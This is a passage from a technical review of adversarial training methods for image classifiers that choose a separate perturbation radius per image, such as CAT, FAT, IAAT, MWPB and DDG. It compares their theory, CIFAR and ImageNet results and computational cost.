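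The main results are for a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. With cross-entropy, CAT reached 93.48% clean accuracy, 73.38% under 20-step PGD and 61.88% under an $L_\infty$ version of the Carlini–Wagner attack. A second version, which adds a loss on the difference between scores, reached 89.61%, 73.16% and 71.67% on the same measures. The best earlier method in the comparison reached 58.56% under PGD, so the claimed improvement was very large, at almost 15 points.

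The tests all predate AutoAttack, and several details suggest that their attacks were too weak. Changing the attack loss lowered the first version's robust accuracy by 11.5 points, compared with about two for standard adversarial training. Cheng and colleagues observe that training with softened labels tends to help more against PGD than against Carlini–Wagner. They also report that accuracy levels off as the attack radius increases, whereas a strong enough attack should bring it close to zero at large radii. Running PGD for 500 steps lowered accuracy by only about 2%, but extra steps help little if the loss gives the attack a poor gradient.

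Cheng and colleagues also prove a generalisation bound that depends on the average of $1/m_i$, where $m_i$ is a margin that allows changes to both the input and the network's output. Margins of 1 and 9 give an average of 0.56, while two margins of 5 give 0.20, so the smallest margins affect the average most. The bound supports enlarging small margins, but it doesn't show that CAT's update does so better than a fixed radius, and CAT keeps the radius small for any image on which PGD keeps fooling the network.

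*Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) also adjusts individual radii and softened labels together. It ranks the images by prediction confidence to set the radii, instead of testing each one with attacks.

### FAT: stopping the attack soon after the prediction flips

Friendly Adversarial Training (FAT) needs no stored radius. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, run ordinary PGD but check the prediction at every step. Once the prediction is wrong, PGD takes $\tau$ more steps and stops. If $t_i$ is the number of steps for image $i$ and $K$ is the maximum, then

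$$t_i=\min\big(t_i^{\text{flip}}+\tau,\;K\big),$$

where $t_i^{\text{flip}}$ is the first step at which the classifier is wrong. With a step size of $\alpha$ and a start at the clean image, no pixel can move further than $t_i\alpha$. Each image thus gets its own effective radius, even though the nominal radius is the same for all.

In the earlier linear example, the correct class leads by $2a+b-1$ and the image starts at $(1,1)$. With a radius of 1 and ten steps of 0.1, each step lowers the lead by 0.3. The lead is 0.2 after six steps and $-0.1$ after seven, so the image is first misclassified at $(0.3,0.3)$. FAT stops there if $\tau=0$ and one step later, at $(0.2,0.2)$, if $\tau=1$. If $\tau=3$, it takes all ten steps and ends at $(0,0)$, as ordinary PGD does. An image that never changes class also receives all ten steps. If $\tau=0$, an image that is misclassified from the start receives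 none.

Early stopping in FAT approximates an objective that chooses the lowest-loss perturbation in the ball among those the classifier gets wrong by at least a small amount $\rho$, measured in loss. If no perturbation in the ball meets this condition, the objective chooses the one with the highest loss, as in standard adversarial training. The lowest-loss misclassified perturbation and the shortest one, which MMA looks for, both lie near the decision boundary, but they are not the same.

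Zhang and colleagues justify the objective with a bound on robust error:

$$\text{robust error}\;\le\;\mathbb E\,\ell(f(X),Y)+\mathbb E\,\ell^*(f(X'),Y).$$

For an altered input $X'$ in the ball, $\ell^*$ is the lowest loss plus $\rho$ if the classifier misclassifies $X'$, and the highest loss if it classifies $X'$ correctly. The loss $\ell$ can be any non-negative function that is at least 1 whenever the classifier is wrong. Cross-entropy meets this condition if it uses base-2 logarithms, since the correct class can't have more than half the probability when the classifier predicts another class.

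The bound holds because every vulnerable input adds 1 to the robust error count, and even its mildest successful perturbation has a loss of at least 1. It is tighter than a bound that uses the highest loss for every input, but a tighter bound isn't necessarily a better training objective. The bound also assumes that the search finds a successful perturbation whenever one exists.

To choose $\tau$, Zhang and colleagues trained a small network and ResNet-18 five times at each setting. Clean accuracy fell steadily as $\tau$ increased, while robust accuracy rose at first and levelled off at about $\tau=2$. Taking more steps beyond the boundary then cost clean accuracy without improving robustness. Their main results on CIFAR-10 were:

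| Network and loss | Training | Clean | 20-step PGD | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-32-10, standard | Fixed 8/255 | 87.30% | 45.80% | 46.80% |
| WideResNet-32-10, standard | FAT, up to 8/255 | 89.34% | 46.13% | 46.82% |
| WideResNet-32-10, standard | FAT, up to 16/255 | 87.00% | 49.86% | 48.65% |
| WideResNet-34-10, TRADES | Fixed 8/255 | 84.92% | 56.61% | 54.47% |
| WideResNet-34-10, TRADES | FAT, up to 8/255 | 86.60% | 55.98% | 54.29% |
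| WideResNet-34-10, TRADES | FAT, up to 16/255 | 84.39% | 57.12% | 54.36% |

With the perturbation limit at 8/255, FAT gained about two points of clean accuracy with little change in robustness. With the limit raised to 16/255, the gain was in robustness instead, at four points under PGD but less than two under Carlini–Wagner. With TRADES, robustness under Carlini–Wagner did not improve. Zhang and colleagues took the fixed-radius figures from earlier publications, so differences in training may also have contributed to the gains.

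FAT also tolerates large nominal radii. In the ResNet-18 experiments on CIFAR-10, fixed-radius training broke down above a radius of about 0.06, or 15/255. FAT with $\tau=3$ began to lose robustness only above 0.09, or 23/255, and smaller values of $\tau$ preserved robustness better. This is partly because the attacks start short and lengthen as the network improves. The average number of PGD steps rose during training, with small jumps when the learning rate fell.

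Ding and colleagues gradually increased a single radius shared by all images, which had a similar effect, but their model with a final radius of 12/255 had only 79.39% clean accuracy, compared with 87.00% for FAT with a limit of 16/255. Because the networks and training settings differ, this is only weak evidence that FAT's stopping the attack separately for each image helps beyond gradually increasing the radius.

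*On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* (2021) applied FAT with $\tau=1$ to a large vision transformer. Clean accuracy fell from 99.1% to 94.2%, and robust accuracy was about 47%, similar to FAT on convolutional networks. The method also works on another architecture, but these figures don't show how much early stopping contributed. Yang, Kong and Kim set $\tau=2$ and combined early stopping with ARoW, their loss, which gives more weight to vulnerable images.

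*Adversarial Training in Low-Label Regimes with Margin-Based Interpolation* (2024) controls how far each example crosses the boundary by running PGD at full strength and then interpolating to get the training example. A schedule shared by all images sets the maximum radius. In one version, the maximum rises above 8/255 early in training and then settles at 8/255.

### Radii that go stale

A stored radius was set for an earlier version of the network and often for a different view of the image. CIFAR-10 training normally shifts and flips each image at random, so an animal may be fully visible in one epoch and partly cut off in the next. The two views can have different margins, but IAAT and CAT keep one radius for both.

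The best measurements of this problem come from a method that stores whole perturbations. In *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2019) start each attack from the perturbation found in the previous epoch. They first showed that perturbations computed on the network as it was up to three epochs earlier kept more than 93% of their effect. Ordinary weight changes between neighbouring epochs therefore weaken stored perturbations only slightly, although Zheng and colleagues warn that the weights change drastically early in training.

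Random crops interfered with reusing perturbations more than early weight changes did. When Zheng and colleagues reused stored perturbations without adjusting for the new crop, robust accuracy under 20-step PGD was 42.55%. Realigning each perturbation with the image raised it to 50.96%. Turning off random crops and flips instead gave a robust accuracy of 41.64% and lowered clean accuracy. To deal with the early weight changes, they discarded all stored perturbations every ten epochs.

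Stored radii probably suffer less than this. Shifting an image by a few pixels misaligns the whole pattern of a perturbation, but it may hardly change the distance to the boundary. The harm also depends on the update rule. Suppose two views of an image are equally likely, one with a margin of 3/255 and the other with a margin of 9/255:

- CAT raises the radius whenever the easier view resists the attack and never lowers it. The radius climbs to the cap of 8/255, which then applies to the harder view as well.
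- IAAT moves the radius up for the easier view and down for the harder one. The radius wanders between about 3/255 and 7/255 without settling.
- FAT decides when to stop from the current view and the current network, so it has nothing that can go stale.

CAT has the same problem when the network changes. If an image was easy in epoch 30 and is hard in epoch 90, its radius stays at the higher value. IAAT can correct the error, but lowering a radius by 4/255 takes 21 epochs. Increasing $\beta$ would speed this up but also make the radius respond more to chance differences between crops.

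*Taming the Long Tail* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also gives a theoretical reason to change radii slowly. It bounds the final robust loss by two terms, the loss on the altered images seen during training and a term that grows with how much those images change from one iteration to the next. Sudden changes in the radius would tend to increase the second term. The paper's method, RobustLT, sets radii by class, larger for rare classes and smaller for common ones. A class radius doesn't depend on any one crop, but it is the same for ambiguous and clear images of a bird.

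### Radii that a weak attack inflates

IAAT and CAT raise a radius whenever PGD fails, even if PGD has only missed a successful perturbation. In IAAT this error can keep growing. Its training attack on CIFAR takes ten steps of 2/255, so from a clean start it can't move any pixel more than 20/255. Once the radius being tested exceeds that distance, enlarging it no longer strengthens the attack. If an image withstands the attack at that point, its radius grows by 0.19/255 every epoch until training ends. Over the 195 epochs after the warm-up for ResNet-18, a radius could rise from 8/255 to about 45/255.

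That radius is well beyond the 25/255 at which perturbations can reliably fool people, and CAT's cap rules out such extreme values. *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness* (2021), a survey, considers MMA's choice of radius more reasonable than IAAT's because small perturbations hardly ever change an image's class.

On ImageNet, Balaji and colleagues chose the radii with a 10-step attack to save time, although they trained on images from a 30-step attack. If the shorter attack kept the same step size of 1/255, it could move a pixel by only 10/255, while every radius started at 16/255. An image with a margin of 11/255 would then pass every test, and its radius would keep growing. They also set a minimum radius of 4/255, so images with smaller margins get a larger radius than the tests would assign them.

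The CIFAR-100 results give some evidence that ten-step PGD misses more successful perturbations on models trained with adjustable radii. When the test attack increased from 10 to 1,000 steps, robust accuracy fell by 0.75 points for the fixed-radius WideResNet, 1.81 points for IAAT, and 4.43 points for IAAT without warm-up. On CIFAR-10, however, IAAT with warm-up lost no more than the fixed-radius WideResNet.

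Training with a very weak attack can fail more severely. *Make Some Noise* (de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues, 2022) describes catastrophic overfitting, in which a network trained on single-step attacks can suddenly become vulnerable to multi-step ones. If single-step attacks also controlled the radii, the radii would all start to grow just as the network lost its robustness to multi-step attacks.

*Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) found that this collapse doesn't begin evenly across images. It grouped CIFAR-10 images by the size of their loss gradients and trained on each group separately, using single-step attacks of increasing step size. Training collapsed first on the groups with large gradients. False signals of robustness could therefore be concentrated in particular images, and an average over the training set might hide this.

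ATAS, the method that came out of this work, adapts the step size to each image, but the problem remains at large radii. *SORA* (2026) tested ATAS with the same radius for training and evaluation. At 8/255, it had 87.25% clean accuracy and 41.91% accuracy under 10-step PGD. At 16/255, clean accuracy was still 83.89%, but robust accuracy was only 8.86%. N-FGSM, a single-step method from de Jorge and colleagues that adds stronger random noise, had 61.20% clean accuracy and 29.23% robust accuracy at 16/255. High clean accuracy after training at a large radius can therefore be a sign that the training attack has stopped working.

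A weak attack affects FAT differently. If PGD fails to cross the decision boundary, FAT runs all its steps and trains on an image that the network still classifies correctly. The perturbation stays within the nominal radius, and no stored value carries the error into the next epoch.

One could measure how much the radii in IAAT and CAT are inflated by running a long minimal-perturbation search on a sample of training images and comparing the lengths of the perturbations it finds with the stored radii. Balaji and colleagues' visual check of the images can't detect radii that PGD has overestimated.

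## How can a radius be computed from the model's outputs?

Adversarial training can set an image's radius directly from the network's prediction on the unaltered image. This requires no test attack, so the radius can't be inflated by a failed PGD run. It also requires no stored value that a new crop could make out of date. However, the prediction measures the network's confidence rather than the image's distance from the decision boundary.

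### MWPB and SDWPB

Fakorede and colleagues propose two rules of this kind. Both multiply the usual radius $\varepsilon=8/255$ by a factor that depends on a measure $d_i$ of the network's prediction:

$$\varepsilon_i=\varepsilon\,e^{\alpha d_i}.$$

The constant $\alpha$ controls how much the radii differ. With $\alpha=0$, every image trains at 8/255.

In Margin-Weighted Perturbation Budget (MWPB), $d_i$ is the output margin in probabilities, which lies between −1 and 1. With $\alpha = 0.58$, the value for standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10, an image with a margin of 1 gets a radius of 14.3/255, and one with a margin of −0.8 gets 5.0/255. MMA and IAAT train on misclassified images without perturbing them, whereas the radius in MWPB is never below 4.5/255.

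Standard-Deviation-Weighted Perturbation Budget (SDWPB) instead measures how far all $K$ class probabilities lie from that of the correct class:

$$d_i=\sqrt{\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(p_k(x_i)-p_y(x_i)\big)^2}.$$

Fakorede and colleagues treat a small spread as a sign that the network is unsure and the image vulnerable. But squaring the differences removes their sign, so the spread is also fairly large when the network is confident in a wrong class. With ten classes, and $\alpha=0.62$ for SDWPB, the two rules give these radii in units of 1/255:

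| Prediction | MWPB | SDWPB |
|---|---|---|
| Correct class 100% | 14.3 | 14.4 |
| Correct class 50%, one wrong class 50% | 8.0 | 10.6 |
| Correct class 30%, nine others about 8% each | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| All ten classes 10% | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| One wrong class 100% | 4.5 | 9.7 |

SDWPB gives the confidently misclassified image a larger radius than the correctly classified image in the third row, so its radii don't always rank images by vulnerability. The problem shrinks as the number of classes grows. With the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet and $\alpha=0.5$, a confidently misclassified image gets a radius of only 8.3/255.

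Both rules use the current network's prediction each time an image appears in training. In the published SDWPB algorithm, the PGD step is a quarter of $\varepsilon_i$, so the attack can reach the edge of a large ball as easily as the edge of a small one.

In the earlier two-class example, doubling all the scores would raise MWPB's radius from 12.4/255 to 14.0/255 without moving the boundary. The radii therefore grow as a network becomes more confident during training, even if its input margins do not.

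A confidently classified input can also lie very close to the boundary. *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (2026) proves that a classifier can have an arbitrarily large output margin and a tiny loss at a point while its output changes arbitrarily fast nearby. For instance, if the output margin is 10 and falls by 1,000 per unit of distance, the boundary is 0.01 away. The probability margin is still above 0.999, so MWPB sets a radius of about 0.056. Adversarial training discourages such steep changes, so output margins probably track distance to the boundary better in adversarially trained networks than this extreme case implies.

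### Does a high loss mean a larger increase under attack?

Fakorede and colleagues give confident images larger radii, arguing that these images need them to produce useful training examples. They base this argument on a theorem that, when two images are attacked at the same radius, the one with the higher clean loss also has the higher loss after the attack and the larger increase in loss.

The proof starts by replacing the loss with its linear approximation around the clean image. In that approximation, the highest loss in the ball is

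$$L(x')\approx L(x)+\varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x L(x)\|_q,$$

where $q=1$ for $L_\infty$ perturbations and $q=2$ for $L_2$. At a fixed radius, the increase then depends only on the size of the gradient. The second step uses a lemma that an image with a higher loss always has a larger gradient.

The lemma holds for a linear classifier with two classes. If $m$ is the correct class's lead, the cross-entropy is $\log(1+e^{-m})$ and

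$$\|\nabla_x L\|_q=(1-p_y)\,\|\nabla_x m\|_q.$$

A linear classifier's lead changes at the same rate everywhere, so the second factor is the same for every image. A higher loss means a lower $p_y$ and therefore a larger gradient. The theorem's conclusion also holds here without the approximation, because an attack reduces both images' leads by the same amount and the loss rises faster where the lead is smaller.

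In a neural network, the rate at which the lead changes varies from image to image, which can reverse the order. The table compares two images in a two-class problem under an attack of radius 0.3, assuming that each lead keeps falling at the rate shown:

| | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|
| Lead of the correct class | 2 | 3 |
| Fall in the lead per unit of distance | 1 | 10 |
| Clean loss | 0.127 | 0.049 |
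| Size of the loss gradient | 0.119 | 0.474 |
| Loss after the attack, linear approximation | 0.163 | 0.191 |
| Loss after the attack, exact | 0.168 | 0.693 |

Image A has the higher clean loss, but image B has both the larger increase and the higher final loss, which contradicts both parts of the theorem. The linear approximation also greatly underestimates the damage to image B, which the attack moves to the boundary. Even a linear classifier can violate the lemma if it has three or more classes, because the lead over one class may change faster than the lead over another.

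Fakorede and colleagues take the lemma from Katharopoulos and Fleuret (2017), in *Biased Importance Sampling for Deep Neural Network Training*, who wanted a way to choose, with little computation, which examples to train on more often. But the original lemma concerns the gradient with respect to the network's output, not its input. The gradient with respect to the input also depends on the rate at which the output changes with the input, and this rate varies in a deep network. Katharopoulos and Fleuret also found that losses and gradients with respect to the weights generally rose together, but in a language model some examples had a high loss and a very small gradient.

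The theorem may still describe a common tendency, since $1-p_y$ is tiny for very confident predictions. But it is of little use for comparing clearly misclassified images. With two classes, $1-p_y$ is 0.88 when the correct class's logit trails by 2 and nearly 1 when it trails by 6, so the slope of the lead mostly determines which image has the larger gradient.

A second theorem is that a larger radius raises the highest loss in the ball. A larger ball contains the smaller one, so the maximum can't fall, but this doesn't show that training on the higher loss helps. Fakorede and colleagues cite Mądry and colleagues for a link between better maxima and robustness. But enlarging the ball trains the network against a different attack, while that link concerns finding a higher loss within the same ball, which makes the training attack stronger at the test radius.

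MWPB also corrects for only a small part of the difference in loss gradients between examples. In the two-class linear model, the loss gradient at a probability margin of 0.9 is a tenth of its size at the boundary, but MWPB enlarges the radius by a factor of only 1.7.

*Wasserstein distributional adversarial training for deep neural networks* (2025) uses gradient size in the opposite way, setting each training batch's perturbation budget in proportion to the typical size of its loss gradients. If the lemma held, the batches with larger budgets would tend to be those with high losses, whose images get smaller radii under MWPB. The Wasserstein method models an attacker who has a limited total budget and can use more of it where the loss rises fastest, whereas MWPB is meant to raise the loss where it rises slowly.

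### Results with MWPB and SDWPB

Large radii can make early training difficult, so Fakorede and colleagues use a fixed radius of 4/255 for the first 80 of 110 epochs. They switch to individual radii in epoch 81, around when the learning rate is first cut. The table gives clean accuracy followed by accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, averaged over three runs. The network is a WideResNet-34-10 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18 for the other datasets.

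| Dataset | Loss | Fixed radius | MWPB | SDWPB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 86.21% / 51.92% | 86.82% / 54.16% | 86.09% / 54.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 84.70% / 53.06% | 86.09% / 54.38% | 85.62% / 54.49% |
| CIFAR-10 | MART | 84.17% / 51.11% | 85.70% / 53.80% | 85.31% / 53.88% |
| SVHN | Standard | 92.27% / 45.94% | 91.45% / 49.73% | 91.06% / 48.58% |
| SVHN | TRADES | 90.85% / 46.45% | 90.35% / 50.11% | 90.29% / 50.23% |
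| SVHN | MART | 91.59% / 43.60% | 91.51% / 48.45% | 91.33% / 49.45% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Standard | 48.83% / 17.91% | 51.21% / 19.75% | 51.43% / 20.45% |
| Tiny ImageNet | TRADES | 49.11% / 16.82% | 52.12% / 18.15% | 53.11% / 18.34% |
| Tiny ImageNet | MART | 46.01% / 19.18% | 47.39% / 20.51% | 46.71% / 20.81% |

Robust accuracy rose in every case, by 1.3 to 5.9 points. ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 gained 1.2 to 2.1 points. Clean accuracy rose by up to four points on Tiny ImageNet and fell slightly on SVHN.

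The CIFAR-10 WideResNet trained with MWPB and the standard loss also did better against two attacks that use no gradients, by 1.0 points under Square Attack and 2.0 under SPSA. Its advantage under 20-step PGD was 2.6 points at 6/255 and 3.5 at 12/255. Adding MWPB to adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which alters the network's weights as well as its inputs during training, raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 53.92% to 56.02%.

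The two rules produced very similar results on CIFAR-10, although MWPB trains confidently misclassified images at a radius of about 4.5/255 and SDWPB at almost 10/255. Shrinking the radii of misclassified images therefore seems to contribute little to the gain in this setting.

Much of the clean accuracy comes from the warm-up at 4/255. Without it, MWPB with the standard loss reached 84.39% clean accuracy, 1.8 points below fixed-radius training, and 53.87% accuracy under AutoAttack, 2.0 points above it. Adding the warm-up raised clean accuracy by about 2.5 points and robust accuracy by only 0.3. SDWPB showed the same pattern.

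The results for different values of $\alpha$ support this reading. They come from the same WideResNet, trained with MWPB, the standard loss and the warm-up:

| $\alpha$ | Largest possible radius | Clean | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 8.8/255 | 88.93% | 56.25% | 51.67% |
| 0.30 | 10.8/255 | 88.29% | 57.80% | 52.58% |
| 0.58 | 14.3/255 | 86.82% | 59.18% | 54.16% |
| 0.85 | 18.7/255 | 85.11% | 59.39% | 54.02% |
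| 1.20 | 26.6/255 | 83.75% | 59.69% | 53.50% |

At $\alpha=0.10$ all the radii lie between 7.2/255 and 8.8/255, so this setting is almost fixed-radius training with a warm-up. Its clean accuracy was 2.7 points higher than the fixed-radius baseline's, and its robust accuracy was nearly the same. Raising $\alpha$ to 0.58 lowered clean accuracy by 2.1 points and raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 2.5 points. Giving every image a somewhat larger radius might have a similar effect.

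With the other two losses, the warm-up may also account for part of the gain in robustness. At $\alpha=0.10$, MWPB was 0.7 points more robust than TRADES and 1.05 points more robust than MART, which are about half and two fifths of its final advantages over them. On SVHN with TRADES, the chosen $\alpha$ was only 0.15, which limits the radii to between 6.9/255 and 9.3/255, but robust accuracy rose by 3.7 points. Such small differences in radius seem unlikely to explain so large a gain. Training with the warm-up and then a single radius of 8/255 would separate the effect of the warm-up from that of varying the radius.

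Beyond $\alpha=0.58$, accuracy under PGD keeps rising while accuracy under AutoAttack falls, so judging by PGD alone would favour radii that are too large. Fakorede and colleagues chose $\alpha$ mainly for its AutoAttack accuracy in these same experiments, so the reported gains are probably overstated. The bias should be small, since $\alpha=0.70$ gave 54.14% accuracy, almost the same as at the chosen value.

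### Ranking the images in a batch

*Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* presents Distribution-aware Dynamic Guidance (DDG), a single-step method that uses the images' confidence ranking instead of the probabilities themselves. Its design is based on experiments on catastrophic overfitting.

The first experiment divided each batch of 128 CIFAR-10 images into four groups by the network's confidence. The network trained on one group with a radius of 16/255 and on the others with a radius of 8/255. Training stayed stable when the most confident group had the larger radius, but was prone to catastrophic overfitting when the least confident group had it.

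A second experiment used 32 groups of four images. Lowering the radius of the least confident group to 4/255 raised clean accuracy by 1.06 points, accuracy under PGD by 0.47 and under Carlini–Wagner by 0.41. These gains are noticeable for a change to only 3% of the images. Enlarging the radius for the most confident groups improved robustness slightly but sometimes lowered clean accuracy.

DDG combines the two adjustments. With the published settings and a batch of 128, the radius of the image with rank $r_i$ is

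$$\varepsilon_i=\frac{8}{255}+\frac{2}{255}\big[\tanh(r_i-8)-\tanh(120-r_i)\big].$$

Because the tanh function rises from −1 to 1 within a few ranks, the formula in effect assigns three radii: about 4/255 to the first seven or so images, about 12/255 to the last eight, and 8/255 to the rest. If images are ranked from most to least confident, as in the written description, the most confident images get the smallest radii. The formula achieves its stated purpose only if rank 1 goes to the least confident image.

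Doubling all the scores in a two-class problem would change MWPB's radii but leave DDG's ranks the same. DDG also keeps the average radius in each batch at about 8/255, so larger average perturbations can't explain its results. But an image's radius depends on the rest of its batch, so the same image could train at 4/255 among easy images and at 8/255 among difficult ones. Even when the network classifies a whole batch confidently and correctly, several images get the smallest radius.

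DDG also changes the labels. The target starts as a softened label $\hat y$, which gives most of the probability to the correct class and spreads the rest evenly. If the network misclassifies the altered image, the target becomes

$$\hat y+\gamma(1-\mathrm{Acc})\,y-\tfrac1K\,y_m,$$

where $y$ and $y_m$ mark the correct class and the most probable wrong class, $\mathrm{Acc}$ is the network's accuracy on the altered batch, and $\gamma$ is the softening constant. Suppose $\gamma=0.8$, there are ten classes and the network gets half the batch right. The correct class's target rises from 0.82 to 1.22, and that of the strongest wrong class falls from 0.02 to −0.08. A negative target makes the loss push that class's probability down.

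A third component penalises differences between the network's outputs at the start and end of the attack. Its weight is 1 for a correctly classified image with the largest radius and 3.83 for a misclassified image with the smallest radius. DDG gives the least confident images shorter perturbations but more weight in this penalty.

Removing the components one at a time gave these results on CIFAR-10, at the epoch with the highest accuracy under 10-step PGD:

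| Version | Clean | 10-step PGD | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full DDG | 82.67% | 60.44% | 49.86% |
| One radius for all images | 81.70% | 59.54% | 49.58% |
| Without the label change | 80.38% | 58.21% | 50.87% |
| Without the output penalty | 84.32% | 58.71% | 49.08% |

Individual radii added about one point of clean accuracy and 0.9 points under PGD, but only 0.3 under Carlini–Wagner. In a second set of results from the same ablation, accuracy under PGD was 59.79% with one radius for all images and 59.70% with individual radii. The label change raised accuracy under PGD by 2.2 points and lowered it under Carlini–Wagner by 1.0 point.

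The full method's improvement also depends heavily on the attack. The closest comparison is TDAT, the single-step method whose framework DDG uses. Both used ResNet-18:

| Dataset | Method | Clean | 10-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | TDAT | 82.46% | 56.36% | 48.06% |
| CIFAR-10 | DDG | 82.67% | 60.44% | 48.08% |
| CIFAR-100 | TDAT | 57.32% | 33.56% | 26.61% |
| CIFAR-100 | DDG | 57.98% | 34.42% | 26.54% |
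| Tiny ImageNet | TDAT | 42.51% | 23.98% | 16.64% |
| Tiny ImageNet | DDG | 43.44% | 24.35% | 16.85% |

On CIFAR-10, DDG's advantage is 4.1 points under PGD and 0.02 under AutoAttack. The paper attributes the difference between PGD and Carlini–Wagner to sharper class boundaries, which it argues make it harder to move an image towards an arbitrary wrong class but easier to move it towards a specific one. A simpler explanation is that the changed labels and the penalty make the cross-entropy gradient less useful to PGD. DDG kept its robustness better late in training, and at the last epoch it was 0.8 points ahead of TDAT under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10.

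### Changing the weight instead of the radius

Loss reweighting keeps one radius and changes how much each altered image counts. GAIRAT, from *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020), gives more weight to images that PGD breaks quickly. The paper argues that even large networks lack the capacity to fit every altered image. In standard adversarial training, the number of images that withstand the attack jumps after the first cut in the learning rate, and these images then dominate the updates. If the network still classifies image $i$ correctly at $t_i$ of the $T$ attack steps, its weight before normalisation is

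$$w_i=\tfrac12\Big[1+\tanh\big(\lambda+5\,(1-2t_i/T)\big)\Big].$$

With $T=10$ and $\lambda=0$, the weight is almost 1 for an image that the network misclassifies from the start, 0.88 if the attack takes four steps to cause a misclassification, 0.12 if it takes six, and about 0.00005 if the image withstands all ten. GAIRAT then rescales the weights within each batch, and images that withstand the whole attack have almost no influence. All weights are equal for an initial period, which was 30 of 100 epochs in one experiment.

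*Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) criticises the step count because it takes only a few values and depends on the attack's path. In one example, ordinary PGD stalled after 14 steps and never succeeded, so the image received the maximum count of 50 and GAIRAT would have treated it as safe. A version of PGD with momentum and a better choice of step size succeeded at step 15.

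Their method, MAIL, uses the probability margin $d_i$ instead, normally measured on the altered image:

$$w_i=\frac{1}{1+e^{\gamma(d_i-\beta)}}.$$

MAIL also rescales the weights to average 1 in each batch, and starts using them only after 74 epochs, when the learning rate first falls. The weights depend strongly on $\gamma$ and $\beta$. With the standard loss, $\gamma=10$ and $\beta=-0.5$, so the weight before rescaling is 0.99 at a margin of −1, 0.007 at the boundary and practically zero at a margin of 1. With TRADES, $\gamma=2$ and $\beta=0$, and the weights at the same margins are 0.88, 0.50 and 0.12. Wang and colleagues found that models trained with MAIL were more robust under AutoAttack than those trained with GAIRAT.

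MAIL and MWPB use the same kind of margin but change different parts of the training loss. In the linear approximation, the loss on an altered image is the clean loss plus the radius times the gradient's size. The two approaches turn this into

$$\text{radius reweighting: } L(x_i)+\varepsilon_i\,\|\nabla_xL(x_i)\|_q,\qquad \text{loss reweighting: } w_i\,L(x_i)+w_i\,\varepsilon\,\|\nabla_xL(x_i)\|_q.$$

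Suppose an image has a clean loss of 0.7 and an attack at the usual radius adds 0.3. Halving the image's weight reduces its contribution to the training loss from 1.0 to 0.5, while halving its radius reduces it to 0.85, assuming the added loss is proportional to the radius. A weight of zero removes the image from training, but with a radius of zero the network still learns to classify the clean image. Changing the radius therefore shifts the balance between classifying the image correctly and making the loss less sensitive to perturbations, while changing the weight scales both parts equally.

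With TRADES the two approaches are much more alike, because MAIL then weights only the KL term, not the clean loss. The KL term has zero gradient at the clean image, so for small perturbations it grows with the square of the radius, and multiplying the radius by $e^{\alpha d_i}$ is roughly the same as multiplying the KL term by $e^{2\alpha d_i}$. With $\alpha=0.42$, MWPB's setting for CIFAR-10, that factor is 2.3 at a margin of 1 and 0.43 at a margin of −1. MWPB thus strengthens the KL term for confident images, whereas MAIL weakens it for images that remain confident under attack.

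The two rules can both emphasise an image that the network classifies confidently until an attack alters it, because MWPB uses the clean image's margin and MAIL uses the altered image's. If an attack changes an image's margin from 0.6 to −0.2, MWPB with TRADES trains on it with a radius of 10.3/255, and MAIL gives it a weight of 0.60 before rescaling, above the 0.50 it gives an image on the decision boundary.

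## What does each way of choosing radii add to the cost of training?

Fixed-radius adversarial training with ten PGD steps takes about eleven times as much computation as ordinary training. Each update requires ten gradients to build the altered image and one to change the weights, while ordinary training requires only the gradient for the weights. Choosing a radius for each image can add almost no computation or multiply the total several times.

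### Counting passes

A backward pass takes roughly twice as long as a forward pass, so a forward pass alone takes about a third as long as the two combined. The table applies this rule to the published algorithms, with ten PGD steps throughout. The figures are calculated, not measured, and real code may use one more or one fewer forward pass.

| Method, per image and update | Combined passes | Forward passes alone | Total, in combined passes | Relative to fixed radius |
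|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed radius | 11 | 0 | 11.0 | 1.0 |
| CAT | 11 | 0 | 11.0 | 1.0 |
| MWPB or SDWPB | 11 | 1 | 11.3 | 1.03 |
| MMA, misclassified image | 1 | 1 | 1.3 | 0.1 |
| MMA, correct image, margin below $d_{\max}$ | 12 | 12 | 16.0 | 1.5 |
| IAAT, one test attack | 21 | 2 | 21.7 | 2.0 |
| IAAT, two test attacks | 31 | 3 | 32.0 | 2.9 |
| Bisection with a full PGD run in each of ten trials | 101 | 10 | 104.3 | 9.5 |

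CAT adds no computation because the attack that tests the radius also produces the training image. MMA uses forward passes to sort the images into correctly classified and misclassified, check the result of PGD, and carry out the ten bisection steps that Ding and colleagues always use. Its loss also needs two combined passes, one on the clean image and one on the altered image.

MMA skips the search on misclassified images, which lowers its average number of passes per image. If 34% of the images in a batch are misclassified, the average is 11 passes, the same as for fixed-radius training. The share is usually higher early in training, so MMA can need fewer passes than fixed-radius training at that stage. Training time may fall by less than the number of passes, because a GPU works less efficiently on a small batch.

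IAAT takes more computation per image as training goes on. While an image's radius is still growing, IAAT runs only one attack, which tests a larger radius. Once the radius has settled, the image fails that test and IAAT has to run a second attack at the current radius.

FAT stops the attack soon after the prediction changes, so it can use less compute than fixed-radius training. If the prediction changes at the third step and FAT takes one step more, the image needs five passes instead of eleven. The reduction shrinks as the network improves and attacks take more steps. It also depends on the code removing finished images from the batch, because otherwise every image takes as many passes as the slowest one.

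### Do MMA and IAAT search exhaustively?

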